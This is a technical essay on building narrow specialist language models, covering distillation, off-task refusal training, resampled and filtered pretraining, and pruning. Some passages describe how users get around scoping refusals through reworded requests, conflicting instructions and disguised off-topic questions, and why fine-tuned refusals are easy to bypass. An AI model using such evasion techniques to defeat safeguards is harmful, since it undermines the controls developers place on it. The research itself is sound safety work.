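A loss of 12.38 is about what a model would get by treating all of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary as equally likely. By this measure the model had lost its Korean, but a little retraining brought it back. When Lee and colleagues distilled the suppressed model into random weights, the new student relearned Korean much more slowly than its teacher, in some cases nearly as slowly as the model retrained without any Korean. That model is the right baseline because even it learns some Korean in 500 steps.

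The result was weaker when the teacher still showed some of the skill. One method left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy in multiplication and division and cut its accuracy in addition and subtraction to 62%. Its student relearned more slowly than the teacher but faster than the retrained model. A student trained from scratch does not inherit what is hidden in the old weights, but it can still learn whatever shows in the teacher's outputs.

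The transfer set for these students was the whole pretraining mixture, including the Korean text or the multiplication problems, and they trained for as many steps as the original model, so they weren't narrow specialists. The experiments therefore test the effect of fresh weights, not narrow data. The models were also weak, since a loss of 4.94 on English corresponds to a perplexity of about 140.

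### Starting points in between

Lee and colleagues also tried partly damaged starting weights:

θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

Here N is a set of random weights, β sets their size, and α sets how much of the suppressed model to discard. As α rose from 0.1 to 0.8, the distilled students became more resistant to relearning. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in proportion to α. We would expect this if the starting weights held the hidden skill.

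Another test shows how little general knowledge a student may regain from a teacher. The researchers damaged Gemma 2 2B by shrinking its weights, without adding noise, and then distilled it on 300 million tokens of web pages, Wikipedia articles and answers to instructions. The original model scored 55% on MMLU. The distilled model scored 49% at a shrinkage α of 0.25, 37% at 0.35, and 25% at 0.6, the same as guessing.

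Even at 0.6, the student started with a shrunken copy of the original weights. It was then trained on a wide range of subjects, using six times as many tokens as the transfer set assumed for a typical specialist. If that didn't restore any exam knowledge, a randomly initialized network is very unlikely to gain much of it from 50 million tokens of radiology. It is therefore reasonable to expect a student trained from scratch to lack knowledge of distant subjects, though these results don't test that directly.

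### Two students with the same score

A direct test would compare two students that differ only in their starting weights. A researcher could take Qwen3 0.6B and a randomly initialised copy, then distil the same teacher into both on the same radiology transfer set until they did equally well on new reports. Both students would then answer questions on history, French and programming. Finally, the researcher would retrain both on some of the facts they got wrong and plot how quickly their answers to other questions improved.

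Getting the two students to equal scores is difficult. In Grangier and colleagues' experiments, a from-scratch model needed 64 million tokens to reach roughly the level that a pretrained one reached with one million. A pretrained student that stops as soon as the scores match will have had much less training, and so less opportunity to forget what it learned in pretraining. The experiment therefore needs a second pretrained student that trains on the whole transfer set. It may also need a far larger transfer set than a real developer would use, so that the from-scratch student becomes good enough to count as a specialist.

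The retraining stage also needs a control, like Luo and colleagues' English-only model. Here, the control would be a model pretrained on broad text with the Roman history removed.

A further comparison would separate the teacher's contribution from the transfer set's. If the from-scratch student has off-task knowledge when trained on soft labels but not when trained on the teacher's written answers, the probabilities must have supplied it. If it has the same knowledge in both cases, the text is the likely source.

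A complete version of this experiment may already exist, but the closest studies each leave out an important part. Michaud and colleagues made small networks that had to recognise even digits with at least 97% accuracy. They trained some from scratch, distilled others from a network that could recognise all ten digits, and pruned others from that network. This matched the networks on task accuracy, but they didn't test any of them on odd digits. *On Good Practices for Task-Specific Distillation of Large Pretrained Visual Models* (2024) compares a pretrained student with one that starts from random weights, but the two have different architectures.

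| Study | What it offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Same architecture, teacher and transfer set; two starting points; relearning curves | A narrow transfer set |
| Turc and colleagues | Same architecture, teacher and transfer set; two starting points | Off-task tests and relearning |
| Michaud and colleagues, even digits | Narrow data; a common accuracy threshold | Off-task tests and relearning; a teacher for the pruned networks |
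| *On Good Practices for Task-Specific Distillation of Large Pretrained Visual Models* | Task-specific data; two starting points | A common architecture; off-task tests and relearning |

A first version of the experiment could use the even-digit task, which needs little compute. One student would start from a network trained on all ten digits and the other from random weights, and both would train only on even digits with the same teacher. Hinton and colleagues' results suggest that the random-start student would recognise many odd digits after a bias correction if it learned from soft labels. If it learned from ordinary labels, nothing in its training would show which output corresponds to a 3, while the pretrained student might still classify a 3 correctly.

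## Can the inherited breadth be reduced without giving up the pretrained start?

A student trained from scratch needs far more narrow data than a pretrained one, and nobody can yet predict how much narrow training it would take to erase a pretrained student's general knowledge. A developer who wants both a pretrained start and a narrow model therefore has to train the specialist to refuse off-task requests, narrow the pretraining itself, or remove parts of the network.

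### Refusing off-task requests

The option that takes the least effort is to have the model refuse requests outside its specialty. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) call this scoping in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*. They gave a model one set of requests to accept and another to reject, usually 2,048 of each, then tested it on new requests of both kinds and on kinds that were in neither set.

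The comparison covered six methods. The simplest was a system prompt, a standing instruction that told the model to refuse anything outside its task. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to answer off-task requests with "I cannot answer that", and direct preference optimisation (DPO) taught it to prefer that sentence to a real answer. A probe accepted or rejected each request based on the model's activations. Circuit breakers, a method from earlier safety research, trained the model to scramble its activations on off-task requests. The sixth method was fine-tuning followed by circuit breakers.

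Circuit breakers use two losses. If r₀(x) stands for the model's activations on request x before training and r(x) for those after it, then

L_accept = |r(x) − r₀(x)|²

L_reject = max(0, cos(r(x), r₀(x)))

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first loss keeps the activations on accepted requests unchanged. The second pushes those on rejected requests to right angles with their old values, which makes the answer incoherent. One such model repeated the word "words" when asked for a letter to its younger self, and the researchers counted this as a refusal.

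The table gives results for Mistral 7B in two roles. In the first, it handled text tasks such as summaries and dialogue, and its off-task training examples were maths and simulated programs. In the second, it handled maths and programming, and the text tasks were its off-task examples. The new off-task requests were general questions and everyday requests.

| Method | Text model: own tasks refused | Text model: new off-task requests refused | Maths model: own tasks refused | Maths model: new off-task requests refused |
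|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| DPO | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |
| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

With every method except the system prompt, models refused at least 95% of off-task requests of the kinds used in training. Getting them to refuse unfamiliar kinds was much harder. After fine-tuning, the text model refused fewer of these than it did with the system prompt alone, perhaps because it had learned to refuse requests for maths and programs specifically. Yunis and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked best with varied off-task examples, while circuit breakers worked better with less varied ones. Most methods worked well with as few as 128 examples. The probe performed well overall but poorly on smaller models,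 which is a drawback because most specialists are small.

The researchers also tested the methods against users who try to get around a refusal. These users could change only the text of the request, for example by adding conflicting instructions or having another model repeatedly rewrite it. System prompts and fine-tuning performed poorly, and DPO was unreliable. Circuit breakers and the probe did better, although the probe also refused many legitimate requests. None of the methods came close to perfect.

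Differences in the models' activations may explain this. Fine-tuning and DPO changed the activations mainly at the last few tokens of the prompt, while circuit breakers changed them throughout. A fine-tuned model apparently processes most of an off-task request as it did before fine-tuning, then switches to a refusal at the end, so a different wording could easily prevent the switch.

Later work suggests that disguised requests are a serious problem for system prompts even in much larger models. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) used prompts to turn 20 open models into 21 kinds of specialist assistant. They asked each one 3,351 factual questions from MMLU, first directly and then disguised as relevant to the assistant's job. The table gives some of the English results.

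| Model | On-topic requests accepted | Direct off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.5% | 99.0% | 46.0% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

Mistral 24B got the highest overall score but refused more than a quarter of the requests it was supposed to accept. Reminding the models of their instructions helped a good deal. These models are general assistants with a prompt, so a specialist with refusal training might do better. Still, a tester who asked Qwen3 235B only direct questions would have badly overestimated how narrow it was.

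A developer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and add a separate check for out-of-domain text. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) split the activations of Gemma 2 into thousands of features that are easier to interpret. They kept the ten strongest features in each layer for each text, then counted how often one feature led to another in the next layer on texts from the chosen domain. The method treats a text with unusual transitions as out of domain, and it needs no examples of off-task requests. In a crude version, an outside text looked more unusual than a text from the domain 92% of the time, compared with 84% when the researchers ignored the transitions. The full method did much worse with the 2-billion-parameter model when they divided requests into 150 narrowly defined types.

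None of this shows that a model lacks off-task knowledge. Yunis and colleagues trained their models with LoRA adapters, so anyone who has the files can restore the original model. *Deep forgetting and unlearning for safely scoped LLMs*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, sets a stricter standard, under which a model in a high-stakes job should have only the knowledge the job requires. Refusal training can't meet that standard because it changes only which answers the model gives.

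### Choosing the pretraining text

A developer who can afford a new pretraining run can choose text that suits the specialty, for example by clustered importance sampling. An early version of this method, with 1,024 clusters of web pages, produced the best small models in an Apple study. *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered Importance Sampling* (Grangier, Fan and colleagues, 2024) scaled it up and called it CRISP.

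The method first divides a large general corpus into clusters of similar text. The researchers cut 34.6 trillion tokens of web pages into passages of up to 1,024 tokens and used a small language model to turn each passage into a vector. They then grouped nearby vectors, usually into about 260,000 clusters.

Next, they put a small sample of specialist text through the same process and counted how much of it fell into each cluster. To build each training batch, they picked clusters at random in those proportions and took a random web passage from each chosen cluster. The specialist sample therefore determines which web pages the model trains on, but the model trains on the sample itself only during any later fine-tuning.

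Suppose that 3% of a radiology sample falls into a cluster that holds 0.01% of the web corpus. That cluster's importance weight is

w(c) = P(c | specialist) / P(c | general) = 0.03 / 0.0001 = 300

so its pages appear 300 times as often as they would in ordinary pretraining. Clusters that contain none of the specialist sample never appear at all.

The justification is that the loss on specialist text is approximately

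L_specialist ≈ Σ_c P(c | specialist) · L(c)

where L(c) is the average loss on web text in cluster c. This assumes that specialist text and web text in the same cluster are equally hard to predict. Very large clusters make the assumption less plausible, while very small ones make the counts unreliable. With 16.7 million clusters, the model overfitted to the specialist sample.

The gains over a generalist of the same size were substantial. Grangier and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens each, using exam questions as the specialist sample. They used MMLU, the ARC science exams, and a test of telling correct from incorrect solutions to maths and programming problems. Guessing would score about 50% on that last test and 25% on the others.

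| Pretraining text chosen to match | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | Maths and programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (generalist) | 58.4% | 27.5% | 30.1% | 62.2% |
| ARC | 71.3% | 38.6% | 28.9% | 60.9% |
| MMLU | 63.4% | 28.7% | 33.4% | 65.2% |
| Maths and programming | 42.4% | 23.4% | 26.4% | 70.1% |

On ARC, the 1.3-billion-parameter specialist beat a generalist with 6.7 billion parameters, using roughly a thirtieth of the training compute. The method also helped with medical text. After fine-tuning on 14 million tokens of medical papers, a model without pretraining had a perplexity of 25.7, an ordinary pretrained one 6.3 and the CRISP model 5.1. The advantage almost disappeared with 7.5 billion tokens of medical training text.

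In the same table, the maths and programming specialist did much worse than the generalist on school science, an off-task subject, and its MMLU score fell close to chance. Resampling narrows a model less when the target is broad. The model trained on text chosen to match MMLU improved on every test, presumably because MMLU covers so many subjects.

The medical model predicted general web text worse than the generalist did on about 94% of passages. (The paper's text gives 95.9%, but its results table implies 93.9%.) That percentage doesn't measure how much worse the model was, and higher perplexity doesn't show which facts are missing. The generalist was also weak, scoring only 30.1% on MMLU, so it had little exam knowledge to lose.

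Even so, this approach has an advantage over refusal, because a model pretrained only on resampled text has no earlier broad training for a later user to uncover. But it can still learn about Roman history from the pages in its clusters, and a medical model will still learn about pathogens because the method gives it more medical text.

CRISP requires a full pretraining run for each specialist, plus a one-time step of about 5,400 hours on one graphics processor to turn the corpus into vectors. Grangier and colleagues also tested a version that needs less computation for each specialist, using ordinary web text for about the first 90% of training and resampled text for the rest. Its MMLU score was 32.9%, against 33.4% for full CRISP and 31.0% for a generalist after ordinary fine-tuning. This version keeps most of CRISP's gain over fine-tuning, but it also brings back most of the inherited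 breadth, because the model goes through broad pretraining first. A developer who starts from a downloaded base model can use only this version.

Filtering can take one unwanted subject out of otherwise broad pretraining data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical ability this way. Filtering individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering whole documents, and did less harm to other abilities. In their largest models, token filtering slowed the learning of medicine 7,000-fold, measured in compute, and the effect grew with model size.

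That is much stronger evidence of missing knowledge than anything in the CRISP experiments. But a developer has to know in advance what to filter out, so filtering is practical for keeping dangerous biology out of a Python model, but much less practical for keeping out everything except Python.

Filtering also requires a separate model for every combination of subjects a developer might want. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control (2026)* proposes pretraining one model so that certain capabilities are stored in separate subsets of the weights, which a developer can later switch off. An ordinary base model isn't divided this way, so a developer who wants to remove a subject has to find which weights store it.

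### Removing parts of the network

Michaud and colleagues tested whether pruning can reduce this breadth. They used a smaller version of their parity task, in which a network learned two families of skills, each with three simple parities and a composite that combined them. They wanted to keep one composite skill and remove the other.

Their basic method removes the neurons that matter least to the wanted skill. To score a neuron g, they remove it and measure how much the average loss on the wanted skill changes:

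s_g = |L(with g) − L(without g)|

They then pruned in order of score, lowest first, and briefly retrained the network on the wanted skill. Even when they pruned as far as they could without losing that skill, a little retraining could often restore some of the unwanted skill. The retraining used only composite examples, and a thousand steps of those are too few to learn the task from nothing, so some of the original mechanism must have survived the pruning.

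This is because the skills shared neurons. Some neurons scored high on most of the tasks, including tasks from different families. The amount of sharing varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and in some of them plain pruning did remove the unwanted skill permanently.

To separate the skills, the researchers trained the network further on the wanted skill with a penalty on groups of weights, a method known as group lasso. Each group g contains all the weights into and out of one neuron, and the training minimises

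L + λ · Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θ_i²)

where θ_i is a single weight and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root matters. Ordinary weight decay pulls less and less as a weight shrinks, so an unused weight never quite reaches zero. This penalty pulls a whole group towards zero with constant force, and only groups that help enough with the wanted skill can resist.

In the two-weight model, ordinary training on the input (1, 0.5) with a target of 6 left the off-task answer at 5.6. Treat each weight as its own group and add a penalty with λ = 0.1:

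(w₁ + 0.5·w₂ − 6)² + 0.1 · (|w₁| + |w₂|)

The minimum is at (5.95, 0). The first weight contributes more to the task answer per unit of penalty, so the second weight falls to 0. The off-task answer is now 0, and it can't be determined from the weights that it was once 5. The task answer has a small error, at 5.95 instead of 6.

Unlike the ordinary distillation loss, the group penalty favours a student with less knowledge, because every neuron the task doesn't need adds to the loss. After training parity networks with the penalty for 10,000 steps, Michaud and colleagues could prune more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

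### Random pruning of a Python model

It's much less clear that this works in a real language model. When Michaud and colleagues applied the penalty to Llama 3.2 1B while training it on Python files, the model became easier to prune but slightly worse at Python. Pruning without the penalty and then retraining seemed more efficient overall, so they used that in their main comparison. The same method often left the unwanted skill recoverable in the parity networks.

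Testing Llama's parts by removing them one at a time would take too long, so the researchers estimated each part's importance from the gradient of the loss. They pruned the parts with the lowest estimates and compared the result with random pruning. Random pruning did more damage at first, but the difference vanished with retraining. In the models that lost half their neurons, the randomly pruned one had reached a loss of 1.301 by the time the selectively pruned one returned to the original loss of about 1.3.

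If Llama had one set of neurons for Python and another for everything else, random pruning should have destroyed a lot of Python skill that selective pruning kept. The result suggests that the skill is spread across the network, or at least that this method can't find the parts that hold it. Retraining could also have hidden a real difference by letting the surviving neurons take over.

The importance estimates are another weak point. Their correlation with the true effect of removal (on logarithmic scales) was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for the dimensions of the main channel. Choosing dimensions by such a score is close to choosing at random, so the comparison of dimensions provides very little evidence about where Python skill is. Michaud and colleagues also acknowledge that a better pruning method might separate skills more cleanly. *FineScope (2025)*, for example, uses a model's internal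 features to select domain data, then prunes the model using those data before fine-tuning it.

Other attempts to remove single abilities from a model have run into the same difficulty. *SCALPEL (2026)* made small edits to the weights of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to remove 24 abilities one at a time. Scores for almost all the targeted abilities fell, usually with little harm to other abilities. But removing language generation lowered the model's overall capability score from 0.497 to 0.415, and the paper attributes such side effects to parts of the model that many abilities share.

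There may be a limit to what any pruning method can do. Michaud and colleagues point out that if a general model is a large collection of separate skills, a developer should in principle be able to extract the ones a specialist needs. If the model's competence comes from a single general procedure instead, an equally strong narrow model might be hard to make. The parity networks support the first possibility only because the researchers built the task out of separate skills.

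### Outputs, exposure and weights

The approaches differ in what they change, and therefore in whom they can stop.

| Approach | What it changes | Extra cost | Off-task knowledge afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Outputs | A few hundred to a few thousand examples | Still in the weights |
| Resampled pretraining | Training exposure | A pretraining run for each specialty | Weaker, but the chosen pages still supply some |
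| Filtered pretraining | Training exposure | A pretraining run for each set of exclusions | Very weak in the filtered subject, mostly intact elsewhere |
| Group penalty and pruning | Weights | Access to the weights and more training | Unrecoverable in small parity networks, unknown in Llama |

Training a model to refuse off-task requests may be enough for a company that only wants to stop its shopping assistant from writing code, since most customers won't try hard to get around the refusals. It offers almost no protection once someone can download and retrain the model. Changing what the model sees in pretraining protects against both ordinary customers and people who retrain it, but only an organisation that can pay for pretraining can do this. A developer can also combine the approaches, for example by filtering the pretraining data and then training the model to refuse any remaining off-task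 requests.

Someone who starts from a downloaded base model can't undo its pretraining, so they can reduce its breadth only by changing its outputs or its weights. Whether changing the weights works remains unknown without off-task tests of the pruned Llama models. The obvious next experiment is to prune Llama for Python with and without the group penalty, then measure how quickly each version relearns Roman history.
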